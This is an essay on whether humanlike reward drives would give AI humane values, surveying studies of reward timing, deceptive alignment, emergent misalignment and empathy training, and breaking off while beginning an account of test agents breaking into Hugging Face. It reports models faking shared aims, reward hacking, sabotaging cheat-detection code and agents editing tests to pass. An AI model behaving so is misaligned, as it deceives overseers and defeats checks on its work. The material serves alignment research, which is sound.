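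The simulations are too simple to show what those biases would be. Their agents chose between a coin and a wall, or a yellow gem and a red line, and the researchers designed each choice so that the two goals would require different actions. Nothing in CoinRun has feelings, so an agent could not have learned to care about anyone's welfare, however it assigned credit. The networks also began with random connections and had no concept of a coin before their first reward. A learner that already had a rich concept of coins, or of people, might associate the reward with something quite different.

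## Training experiments on timing: reward before or after a world model

The CoinRun agent received its first reward before it knew anything about coins. A child is born with detectors that respond to faces and voices, but she also feels rewards from birth, while her knowledge is still growing. Some of her drives mature much later, including those that arrive at puberty, when she has already spent a decade learning about people. A language model usually receives no reward until it has learned to predict a huge amount of human text. A machine with a copy of every human drive could therefore still receive its rewards at a different stage of learning than a human does.

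### Crude motives or rich ones

Reward given before the learner has a world model can only attach to what it can already detect. An infant or an untrained network might come to like upturned mouths before it has any idea of happiness, and the liking might last. Reward given later can attach to rich concepts such as honesty or the aunt's happiness. But a learner that knows a lot may also know it is in training, and the goal of doing whatever its trainers will score well fits its rewards at least as well as honesty does.

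The small reward predictor shows both effects. Suppose every smile brings a reward of 1, and three things are true each time: the aunt's mouth curves upward, she is happy, and the trainers will give a high score. With the same learning rule as before, the weights settle as follows.

| What the learner can detect when rewards begin | Weight on the mouth | Weight on happiness | Weight on the score |
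|---|---|---|---|
| The mouth only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The mouth and her happiness | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| All three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The learner in the top row acquires the other two concepts later, but by then the mouth already predicts the whole reward, so the learner associates none of the reward with the new concepts. This is the blocking seen in the animal experiments. For a secret favor that makes the aunt happy without producing a smile or a score, the three learners would predict rewards of 0, 1/2 and 1/3. Knowing about happiness from the start helps, but also knowing about the scoring reduces the benefit.

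The crude motive can still fade. Suppose the aunt is sometimes happy without smiling, and the reward depends on her happiness. Each time the first learner sees one such case and one ordinary smile, its weight on the mouth falls by a quarter, reaching about 0.06 after ten of these pairs. In this predictor, a crude motive from early reward lasts only if such cases never come or learning stops before they do. The motive may be harder to change in real networks.

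### Goals first or knowledge first?

The order of learning is central to AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's argument in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* *Deceptive alignment* means a model behaves well in training only because this will help it pursue some other goal later. In the safest order, the model's goals become exactly right before it learns that it is in training. It would then gain nothing by pretending, and further training would not change its goals.

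Hubinger thinks this order is very unlikely for any complicated goal. Early in training, a CoinRun agent scores well whether its goal is the coin or the right-hand end of the level, so perfecting the goal would improve its score little. Most early improvement comes from learning how the world works. Developers also use far more computing power for pretraining, which mostly teaches a model about the world, than for *fine-tuning*, the further training on narrower data that does more to adjust its goals.

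Once a model understands what its trainers want better than its own goals reflect, training can replace those crude goals with a pointer to that understanding, so that the model wants whatever its trainers want. Training can also leave a crude goal in place and produce a model that uses its understanding to pretend to share its trainers' goals. Hubinger compares the pointer to a duckling's rule of treating the first thing it sees as its mother. The rule is simple, but it fails for a duckling raised by people, and correcting every such failure takes a long series of small steps. He therefore expects deception by default.

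David Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that a pretrained model already has concepts of following directions and of ethical limits before it has any significant goals. Reward then only has to attach to those concepts, and there is no reason for training to build a separate, cruder goal. Even if the concepts are flawed, a model whose goal is a mistaken idea of what its trainers want cannot pretend to share their aim, because it doesn't distinguish that idea from what they actually want. When the mistake lowers its reward, training should correct the idea. The dangerous case, in his view, is a model that acquires some other goal before it understands the intended one.

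One reader replied that human raters make systematic mistakes, such as rewarding a comforting falsehood. A knowledgeable model might therefore learn to aim for high ratings, since that goal fits the rewards better than honesty does. Wheaton's estimate leaves out such models because he counts the direct pursuit of reward as a different problem. That definition is fair, but it means that even a very low chance of deceptive alignment would not make humane values likely. Another reader objected that a concept can be part of the model's knowledge of the world without guiding its choices, which is also Byrnes's point about sociopaths.

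Hubinger and Wheaton both think that a language model learns a great deal about the world before training gives it complicated goals. They disagree about whether it already has a goal when it gains the relevant knowledge. An agent that learns from scratch probably does, and so does a child, who wants biscuits long before she understands what adults hope she will become. Wheaton says his argument applies only where large amounts of pretraining data exist, so it doesn't cover these cases.

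Hubinger's argument about order also assumes that early differences in training persist. As evidence, he cites copies of the language model BERT that generalized very differently after fine-tuning on the same data. As evidence against it, he cites networks that make little progress on an arithmetic task for a long time and then settle on exactly the right method, whatever they did before. When he gave the talk, he leaned slightly toward thinking that early differences disappear with further training. If so, the schedule would matter less than this part of his argument suggests.

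If early differences persist, engineers might use them by stopping some of the learning at the right moment, which Byrnes calls "under-sculpting". If an AI first wins approval by being good and only later discovers that it can win more by being sneaky, its makers could stop updating its motives in between. But in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes doubts that sincere goodness would come first. He expects an AI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, in which case stopping early would preserve the wrong motive.

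He also corrects his earlier belief that pausing these updates would tend to make an AI less ruthless. He now thinks that pausing them alone produces things like phobias and risk aversion, and that niceness depends on rewarding the right thing. Seligman's lasting dislike of béarnaise sauce resembles such a phobia.

### Early learning that lasts

Deep reinforcement learning agents sometimes overfit their first experiences and then have trouble learning from new ones. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts that researchers first noticed the problem on toy datasets and thought that networks were reusing poor features learned early on. Later work found it in reinforcement learning and named it the *primacy bias*.

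According to the survey, recent explanations put less weight on early overfitting and more on damage that researchers can measure, such as units that no longer respond to anything, connections that have grown too strong, or a shrinking variety of features. A network may therefore keep its first motive because it can no longer learn much of anything, rather than because the motive is strong. In that case, refreshing some of its connections might allow the motive to change.

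In *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting*, Falzari and Sabatelli (2025) found that the bias gets worse when an agent trains more often on each stored experience. An artificial learner may therefore remain too strongly influenced by its first rewards partly because engineers train it on them so many times. They reduced the bias by selectively altering the agent's connections, and found that even adding random noise to the connections could help.

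Early punishment can also have a lasting effect by discouraging exploration. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes agents that become too cautious in this way after heavy penalties early in training. Such an agent may be able to learn that a place is safe, but it never goes there to find out. Resetting part of what it has learned makes it less cautious, but in one test this also caused significantly more failures during training. A machine given a harsh version of a human drive before it understood its surroundings might avoid people altogether, even if the drive was meant to make it considerate.

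A language model is trained on text before it is trained with reward, so a primacy bias would favor whatever the text taught. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) found that early training data can make it harder for a network to fit later data, and that the effect is stronger in small models. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) studies reward after pretraining in a toy image task. If most of the pretraining images belong to a few common classes, the network represents the rare classes poorly, and reward may then change its features very little. If values behaved the same way, it would be hard for a drive added late to create concern for beings that people seldom write about, but this is an extrapolation from an experiment on classification.

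Childhood also has lasting effects, which may come from the order of experience rather than from a special window in the brain's development. *Lost but not erased* (2026) tested this explanation by switching speech models abruptly from one language to another. The models kept traces of the first language, as international adoptees do, although their training included no scheduled decline in the ability to learn. The paper concludes that order should be the default explanation for such effects, because every learner has experiences in some order. Engineers might therefore produce something like a sensitive period without intending to. Attachment may still work differently from language. In imprinting, for example, a gosling has only a few hours to learn. The matching test can't be run on a child, because nobody could withhold her social drives until she knew about people.

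### Safety lessons during pretraining

Language models allow more direct tests, because researchers can choose when to train a model on material about how to behave. In an early experiment, Korbak and colleagues (2023) used human preferences during pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach made text less toxic than adding the preferences in fine-tuning did, though only in networks with about 100 million adjustable connections.

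Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion connections on 600 billion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The safety material included harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refused a harmful request. The researchers added this material at the start, after 20 percent of the tokens, after 60 percent, or never. Until they added it, the models trained only on safe text.

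With ordinary text generation, the models that were first given the material after 20 or 60 percent of training were the safest. The model trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe before fine-tuning. After further training on harmless mathematics problems, introducing the material at about 20 percent gave the best result. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may need a general grasp of language and the world before it can absorb safety lessons, and that earlier lessons might produce shallow rules. Their hypothesis resembles the idea that early reward attaches to crude features.

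A second way of generating text worked best when the training data had included a harm marker from the beginning. The researchers had inserted the marker at random places in harmful passages, so the model learned to predict it when text was harmful. While the model wrote, a search procedure discarded the half of its candidate continuations that seemed most likely to lead to the marker. A simple probe could also separate safe from harmful text more cleanly in models trained with the marker from the beginning. An engineer building a sympathy drive would need to teach the model both how to behave and a label that outside code can read, and the best time to teach each may differ.

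The experiment varied the amount of safety material as well as its timing, because models that started on it earlier also saw more of it. The four models trained on mixtures containing safety material for 600, 480, 240 and 0 billion tokens. Sam and colleagues reply that more material did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing matters too. But an intermediate amount might work best, which would explain the result without any effect of timing.

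In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn how to behave from what people write about AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion connections on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1 percent of the training text consisted of synthetic documents in which AIs in difficult situations behaved well or badly. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in only some of the scenarios.

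| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same further training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The early material still made a difference afterward. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the test measures a model's predictions of how an AI assistant would act in a short written scenario, which is a much weaker test of values than a favor that requires sacrifice and that nobody will hear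 about.

Surprisingly, after this further training, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that knowing more about bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target. Sam and colleagues found that training on only safe text produced the least safe model, which fits this explanation. A learner may need a concept of harm before any training can make it averse to harm, which would be an advantage of putting knowledge first.

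Tice and colleagues also varied the timing of the documents, training some models on them throughout, some during the last 9 percent of training and some only during the last 1 percent. Before the further training, later documents had the larger effect. Afterward, the order partly reversed. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs throughout made misaligned choices 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for the model trained on them at the end. But the first model had been trained on about ten times as many of the documents, and pretraining was too expensive for the researchers to repeat runs with different random starts, so a gap of 2 points is too small to support a claim about timing.

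In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took pretrained models and, before fine-tuning their behavior, trained them on synthetic documents about a Model Spec, a description of how a model should behave. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which Model Spec the documents described. This is good evidence that the effect of later training depends on what the model has already learned. The models all followed the same training schedule, however, so the experiment shows why order could matter but does not test whether it does.

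### What survives later training

If what a model learns early lasts longer than what it learns late, a drive might have to act from the start of training to have a lasting effect. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding by Ji and colleagues (2025) that further fine-tuning quickly erases behavior learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behavior learned in pretraining is much more robust. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) also describes work in which behavior from pretraining was harder to remove afterward. But pretraining usually uses far more data, so the behavior could last longer because of quantity and repetition as much as because it was learned first.

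Early training can also have effects that a test right after training misses. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models trained on general text, then on music, and then on a collection of other tasks. Some of the models had also seen music during the first stage. The two groups performed about equally well on music after the second stage but differed substantially after the third, when the models with early exposure had often kept much more of their ability. Two machines might likewise seem equally kind right after training and show a difference only after both had been trained on other tasks.

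*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when later training has weakened a model's safe behavior, a second round of safety training restores it much faster than the first round produced it. So even after a behavior disappears, traces of the earlier fine-tuning can help the model relearn it, as with the forgotten language in the speech models.

The effects of late reward may also last. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for beneficial traits and then fine-tuned on harmful examples. Its scores on three broad tests of alignment fell by about 0.10 on average, compared with about 0.36 for a model that received the same harmful training without the earlier rewards. But the second model had received no reinforcement learning of this kind, and the paper acknowledges that a large amount of reinforcement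 learning might entrench whatever behavior it rewards. That would be a problem if the reward had attached to the wrong thing.

### Has anyone isolated order?

A clean test would train two learners on the same material in the same amounts but in opposite orders, then put both through the same final stage so that any difference isn't just due to which material they saw most recently. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) comes close. It compared training on abstract data before ordinary language with training on the same amount afterward, then fine-tuned every model to answer questions. The abstract data improved the answers when it came first, but brought no average improvement when it came after the language training, even with the best learning rate tested. Order alone can therefore affect what a network gains from its training, at least for a skill.

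Two learners trained in different orders may still carry traces of that order after sharing a final stage. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a language model in six stages and found that its internal activity reflected how recently it had trained on each set of data. Thirty more passes through all the data mixed together did not erase the pattern. This finding does not establish whether such a trace affects a model's choices.

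None of these studies tests the effect of timing on values as cleanly. Sam and colleagues changed the amount of safety material along with its timing, and so did Tice and colleagues when they compared material throughout training with material at the end. Both also trained their models mainly to predict text, whereas a drive gives a reward that depends on what the learner does or thinks.

That dependence makes the timing of reward especially hard to isolate. An untrained language model produces gibberish, so a drive satisfied by a person's approval of honest answers would give it almost no reward, though the same drive would often reward a model that had already learned from text. Researchers could avoid this problem by attaching scores to a fixed set of passages, some honest and some that only look honest to a careless reader, and training two networks to predict the scores. One network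 would train on the scored passages before most of its other text, and the other would train on them afterward. Both would then train on the same further text and receive the same brief training to choose answers by predicted score. If the early network chose answers that only looked honest and the late one chose truthful answers, the order would be the most likely cause.

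## Training experiments on pretrained language models

When an engineer gives a drive to an untrained network, the network has to learn almost everything it does from the rewards. A pretrained model can already write to the aunt in ways that are kind, flattering or curt. If an engineer rewarded it for making her smile, the reward would shape a model that has read many descriptions of why people make each other smile.

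Many training methods also penalize a model for moving too far from where it started. They maximize the average of

R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where R(y) is the reward for a reply y, KL measures how far the model's replies π have moved from those of the starting model π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The mixture of replies that maximizes this quantity is

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the pretrained model's replies to the aunt are kind 10 percent of the time, flattering 30 percent and curt 60 percent. Kind and flattering replies both make her smile and earn 1, curt ones earn 0, and β is 0.5. After training, the shares are about 21, 62 and 17 percent. Curt replies have become rare, but there are still three flattering replies for every kind one, because the reward treats them alike. A reply that the starting model would never produce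 still has a probability of zero.

### Imitating and wanting to imitate

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that the niceness of language models reveals little about what a brain-like AGI would be like. Random outputs almost never form a working proof, so something must explain why an AI produces one. For a language model, he says, 99 percent of the explanation is that a person would have written the same thing in similar circumstances. For a brain-like AGI, 99 percent of it would be that the output was part of a plan the AI's rewards had made it want to carry out.

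The contrast arises because pretraining a model to expect a word also tends to make it write that word. In a brain, predicting what somebody will say involves expected sounds, while speaking involves commands to one's own mouth and throat, and no simple rule converts one into the other. Byrnes says people imitate each other because they want to, and that this desire always comes from reward in the end. For example, you are more likely to try skateboarding if somebody you admire takes it up, and less likely if somebody you despise does.

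Because of this difference, kind behavior is better evidence of future kindness in a language model than in a brain-like AGI with no social drives. Most people who are kind to someone are not preparing to betray them, so kindness in human writing is seldom followed by betrayal. A model that copies the writing also copies this pattern, so its kind replies are some evidence that it will stay kind. The AGI would learn from people only that kindness exists and what it achieves. It would be kind when that served its plans, so its good behavior would be almost no evidence that it would stay kind.

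Byrnes describes two steps in the later training of a language model. First, training on people's ratings removes rude and incoherent replies but cannot distinguish lasting kindness from kindness that would end in betrayal, so the ratio between them stays the same, like the ratio of kind to flattering replies in the calculation above. Training that rewards success by any means then shifts the ratio toward betrayal. He bases the second step partly on his general argument about reward and partly on heavy users' reports that newer models lie and cheat more, but those reports are thin evidence for a trend.

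He makes one exception. A brain-like AGI could be kind without any imitation if engineers wrote a reward function that made kindness and norm-following feel good in themselves, as he thinks the human one does, though nobody knows how to write that code. His argument is therefore compatible with humanlike drives producing humane values in a brainlike learner. It implies that a language model given the same drives would have a second source of values, its training text, which no human child has in that form.

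### How much the percentages can carry

Byrnes supports the figure of 99 percent with numbers he calls "somewhat-made-up". In his example, a prompt asks for a difficult proof. The chance of a correct answer might be 10⁻⁵⁰ for a random network, 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after training on ratings, and 30 percent after training on automatically checked answers. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, pretraining supplies about 156 bits and the later stages about 8, so pretraining's share is 95 percent. That figure depends mostly on the guess about the random network.

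However, choosing between two motives could take very few bits of information. A pretrained model that can write both a sincere friend and a false one has already learned what each is like, which is the hard part. Making one a thousand times more likely than the other takes only about 10 bits. Reward could therefore have a large effect on what a model cares about, even if it adds little to what the model can do.

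In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes extends the argument to future systems. He thinks an AI can accomplish impressive things only by imitating people or by searching for actions that achieve its goals. He argues that imitation cannot take an AI far beyond human knowledge, so any superintelligence will have to rely on search, and will be ruthless unless somebody designs it not to be. One reader replied that a language model trained further with reward might keep humanlike goals because it began by imitating people.

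In reply, Byrnes imagined millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of simulated years. To make progress like humanity's, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks the only way that would work for that long is to test whether the ideas achieve something, and that the influence of the text they were pretrained on would fade century by century. The reader pointed out that people in such a box would also keep whatever worked, without all becoming ruthless, because they have social instincts. If Byrnes is right about the fading, that is a reason to build in drives, since a drive keeps producing rewards however long ago pretraining ended.

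### Does all human imitation run through reward?

Another reader questioned the claim that people copy each other only because they want to. Infants learn between about 8 and 12 months that hidden objects still exist, and no one has to make them want to learn this. The reader cited psychologist Cecilia Heyes's "cognitive gadgets" framework, in which people absorb many mental skills from the culture around them. If children absorb kindness in the same way, a child and a language model are more alike than Byrnes thinks.

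Byrnes doubted the example because no culture treats objects as impermanent, so there is nothing to compare. He also mentioned an experiment in which newly hatched chicks that had never seen another animal behaved as if hidden objects persisted. More importantly, he said kindness cannot be a default that people never think to question, since everyone knows how to be mean and chooses between kindness and meanness whenever they deal with somebody. The reader mostly accepted this but still thought early imitation might influence which social drives a person ends up with.

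The hidden-object example concerns knowledge, which Byrnes already thinks the brain gains by prediction. A stronger objection would need a case in which exposure alone gives people a new desire or habit. Accents may be such a case, because children pick up the accent of those around them without seeming to try. But a drive to fit in would produce the same result, and the two explanations are difficult to separate because children without that drive are hard to find.

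### Does reward select behavior or create it?

If reward only makes some pretrained behaviors more common, a drive given to a language model could never produce a form of care that was missing from its training text. Researchers have tested this premise about reward most thoroughly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. They measure *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table gives an invented example with two problems.

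| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After reward | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Reward has made this model far better on a single attempt and also lost it a problem that it could previously solve.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder version of this pattern in real models. The researchers compared Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion connections before and after reward training, on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the originals overtook them when both had many. On one set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion model solved about 9 percent more within 128 attempts. Lucky guesses probably do not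 explain this, because the researchers read the original model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems it had solved and found at least one correct argument for 24 of them. Byrnes cites the paper in support of his view, though he says he isn't sure how far to trust its numbers.

Evidence from a smaller model suggests that a short period of reward can have a shallow effect. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) broke the activity of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model into features that people can interpret, and tracked them through training on mathematics. The features that grew most concerned formatting, such as step breaks and the markers around formulas. When the researchers added those features to the original model by hand, its score rose from 5 to 19 percent, about the same as the trained model's 17.5 percent. But the score counted only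 answers in the required format. On a measure that ignored the format, neither training the model nor adding the features made much difference.

If an engineer rewarded a model for kind replies, its scores might similarly rise because the replies look more like a kind person's. In this experiment, however, after 2,000 more training steps, the share of correct answers regardless of format rose from 30 to 41 percent.

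Two further experiments concern where a model's new strategies can come from. *Select and Improve* (2026) used worked examples to train some models to reason forward from the facts, some to reason backward from the goal, and some to do either. Training with reward then led the models that could do either to learn which direction suited which problem. Models that could reason in only one direction improved for a while and then stopped, because they had no better strategy to switch to.

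*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why reward alone can stop improving a model. A common method samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer fails, every reward is 0, the same as the average, so the model learns nothing from the reward. In five models, ordinary reward training lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by 0.5 points on average. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points when the researchers repeatedly added a few worked solutions from a stronger model, for problems at the edge of what the learner could solve. The worked solutions gave the learner new ideas, and reward training taught it to use them reliably.

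The best evidence that reward can create a skill comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The team invented a programming language based on an old puzzle game, so that no model could have read solutions in it. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle in one family. Rewarding only complete solutions did not help. The team then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, before switching back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 percent of programs worked. Then success rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved the whole family. In a separate programming task, simulating bouncing balls, reward-trained models coped with harder versions and new combinations of what they had practiced, but did badly when a problem needed a new approach.

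So reward mostly selects among behaviors the model already has when training is short and success is all-or-nothing, but it can produce new behaviors when partial progress is also rewarded. Human drives seem closer to the second case. The aunt can be slightly pleased, so a clumsy attempt to comfort her gets some reward and a better one gets more. A graded drive might teach a language model ways of caring for people that it had never read about, but it might equally teach the model new ways of getting smiles.

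### How few connections change

Reward training also seems to leave most of a network unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten models before and after reward training and found that only about 5 to 30 percent of the connections had changed. Training on example answers changed 85 percent or more. When they repeated the reward training but allowed only the previously changed connections to change, they got almost exactly the same model.

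Much of this apparent lack of change came from rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99 percent of connections receive a nonzero learning signal at each step. But the usual number format records a change only if it is at least about 1/256 of the connection's strength. A connection of strength 0.5 must therefore move by about 0.002, and since a typical step moves it by about 0.000003, the change takes some 650 steps in the same direction to show up. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate in *The Path Not Taken*, most of the apparent lack of change disappeared. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports that more connections change as training goes on.

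Even after allowing for rounding, training tends to change some of the same connections in different models. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different teams had trained from the same starting model, with different data and methods. In one layer, the sets of changed connections overlapped by about 58 percent, compared with roughly 43 percent expected by chance. When the researchers rearranged a network's internal coordinates without altering what it computed, the overlap beyond chance disappeared. So what a network has already learned, and how it stores it, helps determine which connections a reward changes. These counts don't measure changes in values, since a small adjustment to the right connections could make a sincerely friendly model only pretend to be friendly.

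### When narrow training spreads

Training can teach a pretrained model more than anyone intended, which is the clearest sign that the model's concepts affect what it learns to value. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers. The effect also appeared in an open Qwen model, though more weakly.

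In one control, the examples contained the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The model trained on these examples learned to write the same flawed code, but its other answers hardly changed, so the code alone cannot explain the hostility. A natural explanation is that fine-tuning strengthened whichever character best fit the examples. Secretly giving somebody dangerous code is what a malicious person would do, while giving it to a teacher who asked for it is helpful.

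Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. The effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found an internal feature that became more active in the affected models. The feature was associated with morally dubious characters in the pretraining text, and the researchers could turn the behavior up or down by adjusting it. Training on a few hundred harmless examples undid most of the change, so the earlier training had not permanently given the models a new character.

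The experiments above trained models on example answers rather than with reward. Anthropic tested reward in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reward in real programming environments where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it became more willing to cooperate with malicious users and to pretend to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken that code in 12 percent of cases. Ordinary safety training afterward made it behave well in conversations but not in many tasks where it acted as an agent.

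### The same behavior under another description

The researchers then changed the instructions during reward training to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost every time, but the wider misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent. This technique is called *inoculation prompting*. Developers ask for an unwanted behavior during training so that the model is less likely to show it, or related misbehavior, when nobody asks. Since the rewards and the cheating were the same, the model learned to behave differently elsewhere because the instructions described cheating differently.

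In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". When they removed the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still used capitals.

The result resembles blocking. Suppose a network predicts a Spanish answer from its general habits and the current instruction. If the instruction already predicts Spanish with a strength of 1, the error is 0 and the habit doesn't change. Without the instruction, the error is 1, and at a learning rate of ½ the habit rises from 0 to 0.5 after one example. The instruction doesn't predict capitals, so the capitals become a habit either way. This is only an analogy. A real model may follow the instruction imperfectly, and then some of the Spanish habit will still form.

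A list of the rewards given to a machine with copied drives would therefore not be enough to predict its values. Suppose a drive for approval rewards a language model for telling the aunt a comforting lie. The model may become more tactful if it has already learned to class such lies as tact, or more manipulative with everyone if it has learned to class them as manipulation. A network trained from scratch could not generalize in either way until it had learned those concepts. A child might do something similar when she decides what kind of person would tell such a lie, but nobody has compared children and models on this.

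These experiments measured the models' answers and actions but did not establish what the models valued for its own sake. A model could adopt a villain's character because it seemed to fit the training text, and could drop it just as easily. The misbehavior persisted in agent tasks, which makes that explanation less plausible but does not rule it out.

### Training for overlap, and rewards for empathy

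One group of researchers has tried to install the similarity between self and other on which Millidge's theory of empathy depends. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues gave models pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they concerned the model or somebody else. Fine-tuning then reduced

loss = average of (activity for "self" − activity for "other")²

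over the units of a chosen layer. This is a training target rather than a drive, since it never depends on how anyone feels.

In the main test, the model must say which room a burglar should go to if he wants to steal the more valuable of two objects. Sending him to the less valuable object counts as deception. After training, the share of deceptive answers fell from 74 to 17 percent in a Mistral model with 7 billion connections, from 100 to 9 percent in a Gemma model with 27 billion, and from 100 to 3 percent in a third model with 78 billion. The models' general abilities declined little.

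The test measures honesty toward a burglar, and most people would think better of a model that misled him. The models may also have become honest only because they no longer separate the burglar's question from their own preferences, and so name the room with the object they would choose. Even real overlap between how a model represents itself and others would not mean that it cares about them. In the example of Ahmed, the learner simulates his love of chocolate and becomes his rival. If the model later trained on rewards that depended on telling itself apart from other people, that training would push it to relearn the difference. Byrnes raises this objection to empathy by default.

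*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model with a reward that does depend on feelings. The model talked to simulated users, each with a personality and a problem, and its reward was the user's emotional state as calculated by the simulator. On a benchmark of supportive conversation, the score of a Qwen model with 7 billion connections rose from 13 to 79 out of 100, while the model mostly kept its ability in mathematics and programming. This is the closest experiment so far to Sympathy Reward in a language model, and a graded reward evidently works there.

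But the benchmark used the same kind of simulated user as the training. A model that had learned to say whatever raises the simulated user's emotional score would do as well as one whose goal was to make people feel better. The secret favor test would distinguish them by checking whether the model, in the middle of another task, spends effort on a user who would never find out, with no emotional score to gain. The published tests are all conversations in which the person being helped is there to react.

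## Observations of deployed language-model agents

In the published tests of empathy rewards, a simulated user always reacted. Language-model agents now also work for hours or days on tasks such as programming, often with nobody reading their output. Developers first trained them on human text, then rewarded them for completing tasks. Their conduct is therefore a rough check on whether the considerate habits in human writing survive as reward for success becomes a larger part of training.

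### Rival forecasts

Byrnes predicts in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that any superintelligence will be ruthless by default, because searching for whatever best achieves an objective leads to extreme actions even when the objective is mild. An AI that gets reward when a person is happy would look for the surest way to keep that person happy, which might be to drug them. An aversion to lying would become an aversion to getting caught lying. Byrnes says that people who built reinforcement learning agents before language models became dominant regularly saw this kind of behavior.

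He agrees that today's language models, which mostly imitate people, are not like this. He expects a different kind of AI to overtake them eventually, but thinks language models would also lose their considerate habits if developers got them to rely on searching for whatever works.

One reader, drawing on experience with coding agents, replied that an agent that has to make a program pass a test occasionally edits the test, but usually writes the program the user wanted. The reader concluded that it seems possible to reward success without producing an agent that will do anything to succeed, but conceded that this may be hard to maintain over many rounds of training, or when nobody can say exactly what the right solution is. Byrnes answered that the text models learn from includes people pursuing goals, so a model can act like an agent by imitating them.

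That answer makes his forecast hard to test on current models, since he expects them to be considerate anyway. But his account does predict that if two models start from the same pretraining, the one rewarded more for success should be more willing to cheat and to harm bystanders. Another reader pointed out that reward makes up a growing share of training, so studies that found it less important than pretraining may be out of date.

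### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

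Each agent had an exercise from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden code as proof. According to the instructions, any other method would fail. The benchmark's creators intended every exercise to be solvable in the permitted way, but they estimate that 30 to 40 percent are not.

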